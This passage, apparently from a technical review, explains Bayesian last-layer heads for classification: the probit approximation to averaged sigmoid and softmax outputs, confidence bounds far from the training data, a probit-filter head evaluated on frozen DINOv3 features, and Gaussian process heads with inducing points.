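$$p = \int \sigma(z)\, \mathcal{N}(z \mid m, v)\, dz, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

This integral has no closed form, so the direct way to estimate it is to average the probabilities of sampled logits.

For an input with a mean logit of 3, a deterministic head gives a confidence of 0.953. The earlier limits on the average variance were 0.11 for a head with 100,000 training examples and 11 for one with 1,000. Numerical integration gives an averaged probability of 0.950 at a variance of 0.11 and 0.788 at a variance of 11. At a variance of 11, the probabilities of individual draws have a standard deviation of 0.30, so an average of 100 draws is typically off by 0.03, and reducing the error to 0.003 takes 10,000 draws. At a variance of 0.11, an average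 of 100 draws is within about 0.002.

Sampling correlated logits for $K$ classes also requires factorising a $K \times K$ covariance matrix for each input. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, found that drawing 1,000 samples added about 7% to the running time of ResNet-50, a mid-sized convolutional network. The percentage increase is larger for small encoders.

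### The probit approximation

A closed form exists if another S-shaped curve replaces the sigmoid. Let $\Phi(a)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable $\varepsilon$ is at most $a$. If $u$ is Gaussian with mean $\bar{u}$ and variance $s^2$, the average of $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that $\varepsilon - u \le 0$. The difference $\varepsilon - u$ is Gaussian with mean $-\bar{u}$ and variance $1 + s^2$, so

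$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi(u)] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar{u}}{\sqrt{1 + s^2}}\right)$$

exactly.

The sigmoid is close to a stretched version of this curve, $\Phi(\lambda z)$. At zero the sigmoid has slope $1/4$ and the stretched curve has slope $\lambda/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The slopes match when $\lambda^2 = \pi/8 \approx 0.39$, the usual choice, which *MALIBO* (2023), a paper on Bayesian optimisation, also uses. Replacing $\sigma(z)$ by $\Phi(\lambda z)$, applying the exact identity and converting back to a sigmoid gives the probit approximation:

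$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8} v}}\right)$$

For the logit of 3, a variance of 0.11 gives a divisor of 1.02 and a confidence of 0.950. A variance of 11 gives a divisor of 2.31, which reduces the logit to 1.30 and the confidence to 0.786. Both confidences are within 0.002 of the exact averages. Some implementations use $3/\pi^2$ instead of $\pi/8$, which gives 0.81 at the larger variance and is less accurate here.

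### A temperature for each input

The divisor $T(x) = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8} v(x)}$ acts like the temperature in temperature scaling, except that it depends on the input. *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation* (Lu, Ie and Sha, 2020) describes it this way. If every input has the same logit variance, $T(x)$ is constant and the Bayesian head is a temperature-scaled deterministic head. Because $T(x)$ can't go below 1, the variance can only soften predictions, so an underconfident head also needs an ordinary temperature below 1.

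The benefit of the input-dependent divisor depends on how much the variance differs between inputs. Suppose that every input has a mean logit of 3, that 80% of inputs have a variance of 0.11 and 20% have a variance of 11, and that the resulting confidences of 0.95 and 0.786 are exactly right. The expected NLL is then 0.263. The best single temperature gives every input the average confidence of 0.917, for an NLL of 0.286. The input-dependent divisor lowers the NLL by 0.023, even with a hundredfold difference in variance that tracks the true accuracy perfectly.

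If the variances of ordinary inputs lie between 0.05 and 0.2 instead, the divisors lie between 1.01 and 1.04, and a single temperature has nearly the same effect. This case is more likely when there are many labels per feature, so most of the potential benefit is for small training sets and unfamiliar inputs.

### More than two classes

Lu and colleagues extend the approximation by writing the softmax in terms of differences between logits:

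$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-(z_k - z_j)}}$$

Each difference $z_k - z_j$ is Gaussian with mean $m_k - m_j$. If the weights of different classes are independent, its variance is $v_k + v_j$. Applying the two-class formula to each difference gives

$$p_k \approx \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{m_k - m_j}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}(v_k + v_j)}}\right)}.$$

The $K$ results don't quite sum to one, so the last step is to divide each by their total. Lu and colleagues also give a simpler version that leaves out $v_j$ and a more detailed one that includes the covariance between the two logits.

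*Posterior Refinement Improves Sample Efficiency in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) gives a shorter formula, which divides each logit by its own factor $\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8} v_k}$ and then applies the softmax. The result can be badly wrong when the variances differ between classes. For mean logits of 10 and 7 with variances of 11 and 0.11, the exact average gives the first class a probability of 0.79, but the shorter formula scales the logits to 4.3 and 6.9 and gives it 0.07. Subtracting 7 from both mean logits doesn't change the exact average, which depends only on the difference between the logits, but it raises the formula's answer to 0.79. This problem doesn't arise if all the logits of an input have the same variance, because they are then divided by the same factor and the shift has no effect.

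Another shortcut averages the numerator and the denominator of the softmax separately. The average of $e^{z_k}$ is $e^{m_k + v_k/2}$, which VBLL's training objective also uses, so the shortcut gives a softmax of $m_k + v_k/2$. Mucsányi and colleagues include it as the starting point for their own method. When the variances are equal across classes, the $v_k/2$ terms cancel and leave the plain softmax of the means, so confidence does not fall however uncertain the weights are. This makes the shortcut unsuitable for prediction, and a VBLL needs sampling or one of the probit formulas instead.

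Mucsányi and colleagues avoid the problem by removing the softmax. Their heads apply $\Phi$ or the sigmoid to each logit separately and divide by the sum over classes. The average of each numerator then has a closed form or a good approximation, and the only further error comes from averaging the numerator and the sum separately. These heads can be trained with ordinary cross-entropy, but Mucsányi and colleagues chose a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

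On ImageNet, with a last-layer Laplace approximation on ResNet-50, the $\Phi$ version had an ECE of 0.011 in closed form and 0.011 to 0.012 with 10 to 1,000 draws. The sigmoid version had an ECE of 0.010 in closed form but 0.015 with 1,000 draws. Because the draws come closer to the exact average, the sigmoid closed form's lower ECE must come from an approximation error that happened to offset some miscalibration. The closed forms did not reduce accuracy in these tests.

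### When the variance can change the predicted class

The probit approximation divides the logit by a positive number, which doesn't change its sign. Kristiadi and colleagues use this to prove that the approximation never changes a two-class decision, so a two-class last-layer Laplace head has the same accuracy as the deterministic head it started from.

The same holds for any number of classes if they share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Every logit of an input then has the variance $\phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x)$, so the approximation divides every mean logit by the same number and preserves their order. The exact softmax average also preserves the order when the classes' weights are independent. Swapping the noise of two classes gives an equally likely draw, and over each such pair of draws the class with the higher mean logit gets the higher average probability. An average over a few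 random draws can still reverse a near-tie. A head with a shared covariance therefore has the same accuracy as its mean weights, so it can classify better than a deterministic head only if its mean weights are better.

With a separate covariance for each class, averaging over the weights can change the predicted class when there are three or more classes. Suppose one of 100 classes has a mean logit of 1 with no variance, a second has a mean of 0.9 with a variance of 1, and the other 98 have logits of 0. The deterministic softmax ranks the first class highest, with a probability of 0.026 against 0.024 for the second. Averaging over the weights raises the second class to 0.037, so it becomes the prediction. When a class has a low probability, upward errors in its logit add more probability than downward errors remove, so uncertainty raises its average.

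The simpler formula of Lu and colleagues instead lowers the second class's probability to 0.021 in this example. They expect the approximation to be best when one class dominates, because the softmax then behaves like a sigmoid. Sampling is safer when there are many classes and none dominates.

### Confidence far from the training data

The strongest theoretical argument for a Bayesian last layer concerns inputs very far from the training data. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is affine within each. As an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\delta$, it eventually stays in one region, where its features are $\delta a + c$ for fixed vectors $a$ and $c$. A deterministic logit then grows linearly with $\delta$, and for almost every direction of $x$ the confidence approaches 1. A fixed temperature slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

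In a Bayesian head the standard deviation of the logit grows in proportion to $\delta$ as well. For large $\delta$, the 1 inside the square root of the probit divisor becomes negligible and $\delta$ cancels:

$$\lim_{\delta \to \infty} \frac{|m(\delta x)|}{T(\delta x)} = \frac{|\hat{w}^\top a|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\, a^\top \Sigma\, a}} \le \frac{\lVert \hat{w} \rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\, \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}$$

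The inequality holds because $|\hat{w}^\top a|$ is at most $\lVert \hat{w} \rVert \lVert a \rVert$ and $a^\top \Sigma\, a$ is at least $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma) \lVert a \rVert^2$, where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance, the variance along the direction that the data determine best. The right-hand side is finite, so Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that the confidence stays below 1 however far the input moves.

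The limiting confidence is below 1 but can still be very close to it. In the earlier two-feature head, 100 training examples had the features $(1,1)$ and a predicted probability of 0.9, which corresponds to weights of $(1.1, 1.1)$. As the features move outward along $(1,1)$, the effective logit tends to 10.8 and the confidence to 0.99998. Along $(1,0)$, which mixes the familiar direction with the unfamiliar one, the confidence tends to 0.92. More training data shrinks $\lambda_{\min}$, which weakens the bound.

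Kristiadi and colleagues tested the limit on images of random noise with pixel values multiplied by 2,000. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave these images an average confidence of 98.7%, and temperature scaling lowered it only to 98.4%. A last-layer Laplace approximation lowered it to 17.4%, close to the 10% that an even spread over the ten classes would give. On networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same method left the confidence at 99.9%. The theorem covers only two classes, but the MNIST result shows that a limit below 1 may still be too close to 1 to be useful in practice. Kristiadi and colleagues also chose the prior variance to favour low confidence on noise images, so the test was similar to the tuning criterion.

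A follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), removes the confidence that remains far from the training data by adding infinitely many ReLU features in the form of a Gaussian process. With finitely many features, the variance grows with the square of the distance, so the standard deviation grows only as fast as the logit. The added features make the variance grow with the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then grows faster than the logit, and the confidence falls to that of an even guess.

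### Encoders that normalise their features

The limit matters only if features can grow without bound, and many pretrained encoders prevent this. CLIP scales its embeddings to unit length, as *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes. Layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which also fixes the vector's length. On unit-length features no logit can exceed $\lVert \hat{w} \rVert$, so even a deterministic head's confidence has a fixed upper bound.

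Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove a related result for training a whole network. In the infinite-width limit, a single layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network keeps the expected output bounded for every input. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In their experiments with small networks, the plain ReLU network's predictions continued in a straight line outside the training range, while those of networks with layer normalisation levelled off.

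Normalised features carry information only in their direction. A unit-length feature vector has a logit variance of at most $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the prior precision, so the probit divisor is at most $\sqrt{1 + \pi/(8\alpha)}$. For $\alpha = 1$ this maximum is 1.18, which reduces a logit of 3 to 2.54 and the confidence from 0.95 to 0.93, even for the most unfamiliar input possible. For $\alpha = 0.01$ the maximum is 6.3, and the same confidence can fall to 0.62. On such encoders the prior precision therefore limits how far unfamiliarity can lower confidence, and the far-from-data theorem does not specify which value to use.

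### A head built from probit regressions

VBLL keeps the softmax and trains on a bound. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (Marković et al., 2026) instead replaces the softmax with a likelihood built on the standard normal CDF $\Phi$, so that the averages over weights have closed forms.

Their method turns each label into $K$ yes-or-no answers, with a yes for the true class and a no for every other. With scores $a_k = w_k^\top \phi(x)$, the answer for class $k$ is yes with probability $\Phi(a_k)$, independently of the other classes. This surrogate model also gives some probability to impossible labels, with no yes or with several. Conditioning on exactly one yes gives proper class probabilities:

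$$p(y = k \mid x, W) = \frac{\rho(a_k)}{\sum_{j} \rho(a_j)}, \qquad \rho(a) = \frac{\Phi(a)}{\Phi(-a)}$$

Conditioning divides by a number smaller than 1, so the surrogate gives the observed label less probability than the conditioned model does. An ELBO for the surrogate is therefore also a lower bound for the conditioned model, so we can train the head on the simpler surrogate.

The update uses a hidden score for every example and class, equal to $a_{nk}$ plus standard normal noise. The answer is yes if the hidden score is positive. Given the current mean weights, the expected hidden score is

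$$h_{nk} = \begin{cases} a_{nk} + \Phi'(a_{nk})/\Phi(a_{nk}) & \text{if the answer is yes,} \\ a_{nk} - \Phi'(a_{nk})/\Phi(-a_{nk}) & \text{if it is no,} \end{cases}$$

where $\Phi'$ is the normal density. An example with $a = 2$ and the answer yes gets a hidden score of 2.06, which barely asks for a change. If the answer is no, the hidden score is $-0.37$, a strong pull in the other direction. With the hidden scores as numerical targets, the rest is Bayesian linear regression:

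$$\Sigma^{-1} = \Sigma_0^{-1} + \sum_n \phi_n \phi_n^\top, \qquad \mu_k = \Sigma\Big(\Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_k^0 + \sum_n h_{nk}\,\phi_n\Big)$$

$\mu_k^0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance before the batch. In the tests on frozen features, the program alternated between the two steps 32 to 192 times per batch, with a rescaling that speeds up convergence. The alternation has a single fixed point, and the head needs no learning rate.

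The formula for $\Sigma$ doesn't depend on the labels or the class, so all classes share one covariance. Every example counts with weight 1, whatever its predicted probability. The curvature of the probit likelihood, averaged over the possible labels, is only about 0.64 at a score of 0 and 0.13 at a score of 2. Like VBLL's bound, the update therefore makes the posterior narrower than the curvature implies, especially when the head is confident.

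Process noise counteracts this narrowing by adding variance $q$ before each batch, which keeps the posterior variance from vanishing. It is useful even on frozen features, which don't drift, because the filter makes many passes through the training set (a median of 13 to 686, depending on the task) and counts the same images as new evidence each time. With process noise, a batch's influence on the head fades over about $1/\sqrt{\lambda q}$ further batches, where $\lambda$ is the precision one batch contributes.

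For Food-101, which has 75,800 training photographs of food, the tuned $q$ and the typical feature size imply a memory of roughly 90 to 230 batches of 1,024 images, or one to three passes through the training set. The noise therefore approximately cancels the double counting. This estimate is rough because the memory differs between directions of feature space.

For a new input, the head divides all its scores by

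$$s(x) = \sqrt{1 + q\lVert \phi(x) \rVert^2 + \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x)}$$

and applies the formula for the class probabilities. The factor $\pi/8$ does not appear because the head uses $\Phi$ directly. One divisor serves all the classes, so it never changes the predicted class, and a constant $s$ would amount to temperature scaling of the scores. The result is still an approximation to the averaged class probabilities, because conditioning on exactly one yes breaks the closed form.

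### The test on frozen DINOv3 features

Marković and colleagues ran one of the better-controlled comparisons of Bayesian heads, using stored features from DINOv3 in four sizes, from Small (384 features) to Huge (1,280). They compared a linear probe with temperature scaling, VBLL with diagonal covariances, and the probit filter. The five tasks were to classify pets, food, flowers, cars and textures, with 1,000 to 75,800 training images and 37 to 196 classes. They trained each head for 30,000 steps with ten seeds and tuned its hyperparameters separately for each task, usually with about 100 completed trials. They used the same validation set to choose the hyperparameters, the stopping point and the temperature.

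On the Huge encoder, VBLL did not have a lower NLL than the temperature-scaled probe on any of the five tasks, and its accuracy was within 0.4 points of the probe's. The search also covered VBLL's prior scale and KL weight, so poor default settings can't explain the result. VBLL might have done better with full covariances.

At this size, the probit head had the best NLL and accuracy on all five tasks. Its NLL on cars was 0.257, against 0.372 for the probe and 0.388 for VBLL. On pets it was 0.171, against 0.214 for the probe and 0.217 for VBLL.

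These gains can't come from the variance alone, because a shared covariance doesn't affect the predicted class, yet the probit head was more accurate than the probe. It classified 92.9% of the cars correctly, compared with 88.4% for the probe, and its accuracy on pets was 1.7 points higher. On cars, the errors fell by 39% and the NLL by 31%, so better classification is enough to explain the whole gain in NLL. Marković and colleagues attribute the differences in accuracy to the mean weights. The study doesn't test a probit head with a constant $s$ and a fitted temperature, which would isolate the effect of the variance.

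One possible cause of better mean weights is the likelihood, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and so gives a different loss from cross-entropy. Mucsányi and colleagues found that such a loss improved their networks even without a Gaussian over the logits, so a deterministic head trained with that loss might get much of the benefit.

Another possible cause is the optimiser. The search for the probe's learning rate covered 0.001 to 0.03, and the best value for cars, the task with the largest gap, was 0.00101. This is at the edge of the range, so a lower value might have done better. The features were also not standardised, and their entries are small. The filter's covariance compensates for the scale of each direction, but gradient descent on a linear head is sensitive to it. A probe on standardised features, or one trained with a solver that uses curvature, would be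 a stronger baseline.

The smaller encoders give a more mixed result.

| Encoder | Tasks where the probit head had a lower NLL than the temperature-scaled probe |
|---|---|
| Small | 2 of 5 |
| Base | 2 of 5 |
| Large | 3 of 5 |
| Huge | 5 of 5 |

On the Small encoder, the probit head won on flowers and cars but lost on pets (0.464 against 0.437), food (0.408 against 0.387) and textures (0.622 against 0.595). Marković and colleagues searched for hyperparameters only on the Huge encoder and reused them on the others, so the trend could reflect how well each method's settings transfer rather than an advantage that grows with the encoder. The best $q$ depends on the scale of the features, which can differ between encoders. Some runs on the smallest encoder and on food were also still improving when they reached their step limit.

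### Detection on CIFAR

The second test used the Huge encoder with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. Each head scored images by its highest class probability. The table shows FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images that each head accepted, averaged over ten seeds.

| Familiar / unfamiliar | Temperature-scaled probe | VBLL | Probit head |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
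| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 27.6% | 25.6% | 17.9% |

These results are better evidence that the variance helps than the five classification tasks are, because the accuracies were nearly equal. The probit head led the next best method by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on CIFAR-100. When Marković and colleagues repeated the search with a smoother validation score, the selected $q$ was at the lower limit of its range, and FPR95 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN tripled, which would put the probit head at about VBLL's level. The repeated search could have changed other settings too, so it is not a clean test of $q$, but the result is consistent with the advantage depending on keeping the variance from shrinking.

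The choice of $q$ is also fragile. Both searches used validation NLL on familiar images to choose $q$, and a small change in how the search smoothed the NLL led to a value with three times as many false acceptances.

Better detection did not always come with better probabilities on familiar images. The probit head had the lowest NLL on CIFAR-10 but the highest of the three on CIFAR-100 (0.203, against 0.188 for the probe and 0.193 for VBLL), despite having the best accuracy there. Only the probe had a temperature fitted on validation data. Fitting one to every head would have made the comparison fairer, and it would have narrowed the gap if the probit head's confidence was too high or too low overall.

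### Training the encoder as well

Marković and colleagues also trained the whole Huge encoder on ImageNet for two epochs with each head, using five seeds. In this setting the features do drift, as the process noise assumes.

| Head | Accuracy | NLL | NLL on shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with temperature | 88.8% | 0.389 | 0.719 |
| VBLL | 88.7% | 0.403 | 0.704 |
| Probit filter | 89.0% | 0.374 | 0.696 |

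The last column gives the average over four variants of ImageNet, such as sketches and new photographs of the same classes. The probit head's lead over VBLL on this average is within the variation between seeds, and on the sketches it had the highest (worst) NLL of the three. Its clearest advantage was speed, reaching the cross-entropy model's final accuracy, NLL and Brier score in 8.7 hours instead of 17.4.

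To keep the filter's memory at a fixed share of training, the process noise $q$ has to be inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps means dividing $q$ by four. When $q$ was about a hundred times too large, the NLL on ordinary images fell until about the middle of training and then rose. Each head in this test trained its own encoder, so the differences between the heads include differences in their features. A frozen encoder would rule those out.

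## Gaussian process heads and other non-linear heads

The Bayesian heads discussed so far compute logits that are linear in the encoder's features. The variance of such a logit depends on the direction and length of the feature vector, not on its distance from training examples. A Gaussian process head can instead use a kernel based on distance, which makes it uncertain wherever training features are sparse.

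### A linear head is a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process gives the values of an unknown function at any set of inputs a joint Gaussian distribution. Its kernel $k(x, x')$ is the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. The logit $f(x) = w^\top\phi(x)$ of a Bayesian linear head is such a function. With the prior $w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \alpha^{-1}I)$, its covariance is

$$k(x, x') = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x)^\top w\, w^\top \phi(x')\big] = \frac{\phi(x)^\top \phi(x')}{\alpha},$$

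which is the linear kernel. As Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues (2026) note in *Bayesian Scattering*, choosing this kernel gives Bayesian linear regression for numerical targets and Bayesian logistic regression for classes.

The logit variance can therefore come from similarities between examples instead of a covariance over weights:

$$v(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_x^\top (K + C^{-1})^{-1}\, \mathbf{k}_x$$

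Here $K$ contains the kernel values between all pairs of training examples, $\mathbf{k}_x$ contains the kernel values between $x$ and each training example, and $C$ is the diagonal matrix of the curvatures $c_n$. In the two-feature head with 100 examples at $(1,1)$, a new input at $(1,1)$ has $k(x,x) = 2$, and all 100 entries of $\mathbf{k}_x$ are 2. The formula gives $2 - 400/211.1 \approx 0.11$, the same value as the calculation with weights.

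The two calculations require different amounts of computation because the version with weights inverts a $d \times d$ matrix and the kernel version inverts an $N \times N$ matrix. With $d = 1{,}024$ features and $N = 100$ labelled examples, the kernel version inverts a much smaller matrix.

### Kernels that measure distance

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel depends only on the distance between two feature vectors:

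$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The prior variance $\sigma_f^2$ sets how large the logits can be, and the lengthscale $\ell$ sets the distance over which they change noticeably. Matérn kernels also decay with distance but allow rougher functions. The table applies the variance formula to the two-feature example with a linear kernel and with an RBF kernel that has $\sigma_f^2 = 2$ and $\ell = 1$.

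| New input | Compared with the training features at $(1,1)$ | Linear kernel | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | Identical | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| $(3,3)$ | Same direction, three times as long | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| $(1,-1)$ | Unfamiliar combination | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| $(0,0)$ | Length zero | 0.00 | 1.74 |

The linear head has zero logit variance at the origin, because every weight vector gives a logit of zero there. The RBF head has nearly its full prior variance at all three unfamiliar inputs.

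The lengthscale has to suit the number of features. If an encoder produces 1,024 standardised features, two typical inputs are about $\sqrt{2 \times 1{,}024} \approx 45$ apart. With a lengthscale of 1, the kernel value between them is $e^{-1024}$, which a computer rounds to zero. All examples are then uncorrelated, so the head learns nothing that carries over to new inputs. With a lengthscale of 45, the kernel value is about 0.6. Fichera and colleagues recommend initialising the lengthscale at the average distance between training features for numerical stability.

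### Inducing points

A distance-based kernel generally can't be reduced to a finite set of weights, so the exact calculation needs the $N \times N$ kernel matrix for $N$ training examples. Inverting this matrix for 100,000 examples takes on the order of $10^{15}$ operations, and a softmax adds an integral with no closed form. The sparse variational method avoids both problems. Ju (2025) describes it in *Uncertainty Quantification for Scientific Machine Learning*, which builds networks from many small Gaussian processes.

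The method places $M$ inducing points in feature space, with $M$ much smaller than $N$, and collects the function's unknown values at these points in a vector $\mathbf{u}$. The prior over $\mathbf{u}$ is $\mathcal{N}(0, K_{ZZ})$, where $K_{ZZ}$ contains the kernel values between inducing points, and the variational posterior is $q(\mathbf{u}) = \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{m}, S)$. Away from the inducing points, the function follows its prior distribution conditioned on $\mathbf{u}$. The logit of a new input is then Gaussian with mean $\mathbf{k}_x^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1}\mathbf{m}$, where $\mathbf{k}_x$ now holds the kernel values between the input and the inducing points.

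Training maximises the same kind of ELBO as before:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(y_n \mid f(x_n))\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\mathbf{u})\,\|\,p(\mathbf{u})\big)$$

The KL term compares two Gaussians of dimension $M$, so it has a closed form:

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\mathrm{tr}(K_{ZZ}^{-1}S) + \mathbf{m}^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1}\mathbf{m} - M + \log\frac{|K_{ZZ}|}{|S|}\Big)$$

The sum over examples allows training on minibatches. For a softmax, the expected log-likelihood still needs sampling or a bound.

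One pass through the data takes on the order of $NM^2$ operations per class, plus $M^3$ to factorise $K_{ZZ}$ each time the kernel or the inducing points change. On frozen features, if the kernel and the inducing points are also fixed, $K_{ZZ}$ is factorised only once. If $M = d = 1{,}024$, the covariances are as large as those of a dense VBLL.

With a linear kernel and at least $d$ linearly independent inducing points, the inducing-point approximation adds no error, and the method becomes a variational Bayesian linear head. With fewer points, the mean weight vector must be a linear combination of the inducing feature vectors, which limits the classifiers the head can represent.

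### The two parts of the variance

The variance of a logit under the sparse method has two parts:

$$v(x) = \underbrace{\mathbf{k}_x^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1} S K_{ZZ}^{-1}\mathbf{k}_x}_{\text{projected}} + \underbrace{k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_x^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1}\mathbf{k}_x}_{\text{residual}}$$

The projected part carries over the uncertainty about the values at the inducing points. The residual part is the prior variance that would remain even if those values were known exactly.

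Ju points out that deep Gaussian process implementations often keep only the projected part. Far from every inducing point, $\mathbf{k}_x$ goes to zero and so does the projected part, so the reported variance is smallest where the head has the least information. A one-dimensional example shows the size of the error. Suppose a single inducing point at 0 has a mean logit of 3 and a posterior variance of 0.1, and the prior variance and lengthscale are both 1. The confidences use the probit approximation.

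| Distance | Mean logit | Projected | Residual | Confidence from the mean alone | Confidence with the full variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.953 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 0.037 | 0.632 | 0.861 | 0.835 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.002 | 0.982 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.508 | 0.507 |

Dropping the residual part reverses the variance's ranking of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which would ruin a detector based on the variance. Dropping it barely changes the confidence, because the mean logit still returns to zero on unfamiliar inputs. Most of the fall in confidence therefore comes from the kernel, and a deterministic head with the same kernel would have it too. A comparison with only a linear probe can't separate the effect of the kernel from the effect of the posterior. Averaging over the posterior would matter more with a larger prior variance.

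In regression, the residual part can matter much more. Ortega, Masegosa and Nielsen (2026), in *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes*, worked with implicit processes, distributions over functions that a program can sample from but whose density it cannot compute. Their method, GMVIP, draws a random function $g$ from the prior and shifts it to match new values at the inducing points:

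$$f(x) = g(x) + \hat{\mathbf{k}}_x^\top \hat{K}_{ZZ}^{-1}\big(\mathbf{u} - g(Z)\big)$$

The hats mark covariances estimated from sampled functions. Away from the inducing points, $f$ keeps some of the random variation of $g$, and this variation serves as the residual variance.

Ortega and colleagues removed this variation and repeated their tests on nine tabular regression datasets. On Boston housing, which has about 500 rows, the test NLL rose from 3.1 to 2,084, although the model fitted the training rows almost perfectly. On red wines it rose from 0.94 to 26.7. On Naval, Power and Protein, which have thousands of rows, removing the variation improved all four scores. These models trained all their layers on the task, but the results agree with the example in showing that the residual part protects against overconfidence when the data leave much of the input space uncovered.

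### Rewriting a kernel as features

Zhao, Tuo and Tian (2026), in *SIKA-GP*, use a Gaussian process with inducing points in the form of a linear model. If $K_{ZZ} = PP^\top$, then

$$f(x) \approx \psi(x)^\top w, \qquad \psi(x) = P^{-1}\mathbf{k}_x, \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The kernel turns the encoder's $d$ features into $M$ new ones, which feed a Bayesian linear head. Last-layer Laplace, VBLL and the probit filter can therefore all work with a distance-based kernel. This form leaves out the residual variance, so it needs enough inducing points to cover the inputs.

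Zhao and colleagues rescale each encoder feature to lie between 0 and 1, cover that range with a dense, regular grid, and sum one-dimensional Gaussian processes, one per feature. For the kernel $e^{-\theta|x - x'|}$, they derive new features that are mostly zero. With 1,025 grid points per encoder feature, at most 12 of these are nonzero for any value. At $\theta = 1$, the residual variance between neighbouring grid points is at most 0.05% of the prior variance, so omitting it does little harm inside the range. If rescaling squeezes extreme values back into the interval, it hides how far outside the training range an input was.

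Random features need no inducing points at all. SNGP, a method that Jeremiah Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses $m$ features of the form

$$\psi_i(x) = \sqrt{2/m}\,\cos\big(\omega_i^\top \phi(x) + b_i\big),$$

with $\omega_i$ drawn from a Gaussian and $b_i$ drawn uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$. Neither changes during training. The inner product of two such vectors approximates the RBF kernel, and a last-layer Laplace approximation supplies the covariance. The new vector's length is close to 1 for every input, so unlike in a linear head, the variance cannot grow without limit as $\phi(x)$ gets longer.

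The second component of SNGP limits how strongly the encoder's layers can stretch their inputs, which helps keep different inputs apart in feature space. The random-feature head can go on a frozen encoder, but this constraint has to be in place while the encoder trains.

### Training the encoder and the kernel together

Deep kernel learning, which trains a network together with the kernel on its features, usually maximises the marginal likelihood. This objective has a reputation for preventing overfitting because it averages over functions. Sebastian Ober and colleagues showed in 2021 that it can still overfit when the kernel contains a whole network.

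The reason is visible in regression. Write the covariance of the targets as $\sigma_f^2 A$, where $A$ holds the correlations between examples plus a noise term. Up to a constant, the log marginal likelihood is

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma_f^2}\, y^\top A^{-1} y - \frac{1}{2}\log\lvert \sigma_f^2 A \rvert.$$

The best value of $\sigma_f^2$ is $y^\top A^{-1}y / N$, and inserting it turns the first term into $-N/2$ whatever the features are. The encoder can then raise the objective only by shrinking the determinant of $\sigma_f^2 A$. Correlating examples shrinks $|A|$, which is $1 - \rho^2$ for two examples with correlation $\rho$ and negligible noise. But $\sigma_f^2$ grows if the encoder correlates examples with very different targets, so the objective favors mapping examples with similar targets to similar features.

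With millions of weights, an encoder can do this for every training example. The features then lose the distances between inputs that the kernel needs, which also makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Ober and colleagues found that the resulting overfitting could be worse than that of a network trained without any Bayesian treatment.

Freezing the encoder removes most of this risk, since training can then adjust only a lengthscale, a prior variance and perhaps a noise level. The risk returns if every feature gets its own lengthscale. When Fichera and colleagues did this on one medical task with fixed features, the training loss fell from 0.65 to 0.60 but the test NLL rose from 1.34 to 1.37. With features that described the images at five scales instead of three, the training loss fell from 0.74 to 0.68 but the test NLL rose from 1.78 to 2.0.

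The drawback of freezing the encoder is that the head must rely on the encoder's distances between images. If the encoder maps a corrupted image close to clean ones, every kernel will give it a low variance. Lehmann and colleagues measured this effect in satellite images, using centred kernel alignment to compare the features of clean and corrupted images. This similarity score is 1 when the arrangement of a set of points is unchanged. Encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images averaged 0.82 and those pretrained on ordinary photographs averaged 0.61, although the corruptions reduced accuracy for both groups.

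Encoders with more stable features also made more confident mistakes. In these encoders, about 14% of test images had features that moved more than the median distance and still received a wrong label with over 90% confidence, compared with 6% in the encoders with less stable features. This is a correlation across 15 encoders, but one of them, Panopticon, had stable features and the fewest confident mistakes. The stability score also describes the overall arrangement of the points, so it can stay high while the features of individual images move.

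### Regression on frozen image features

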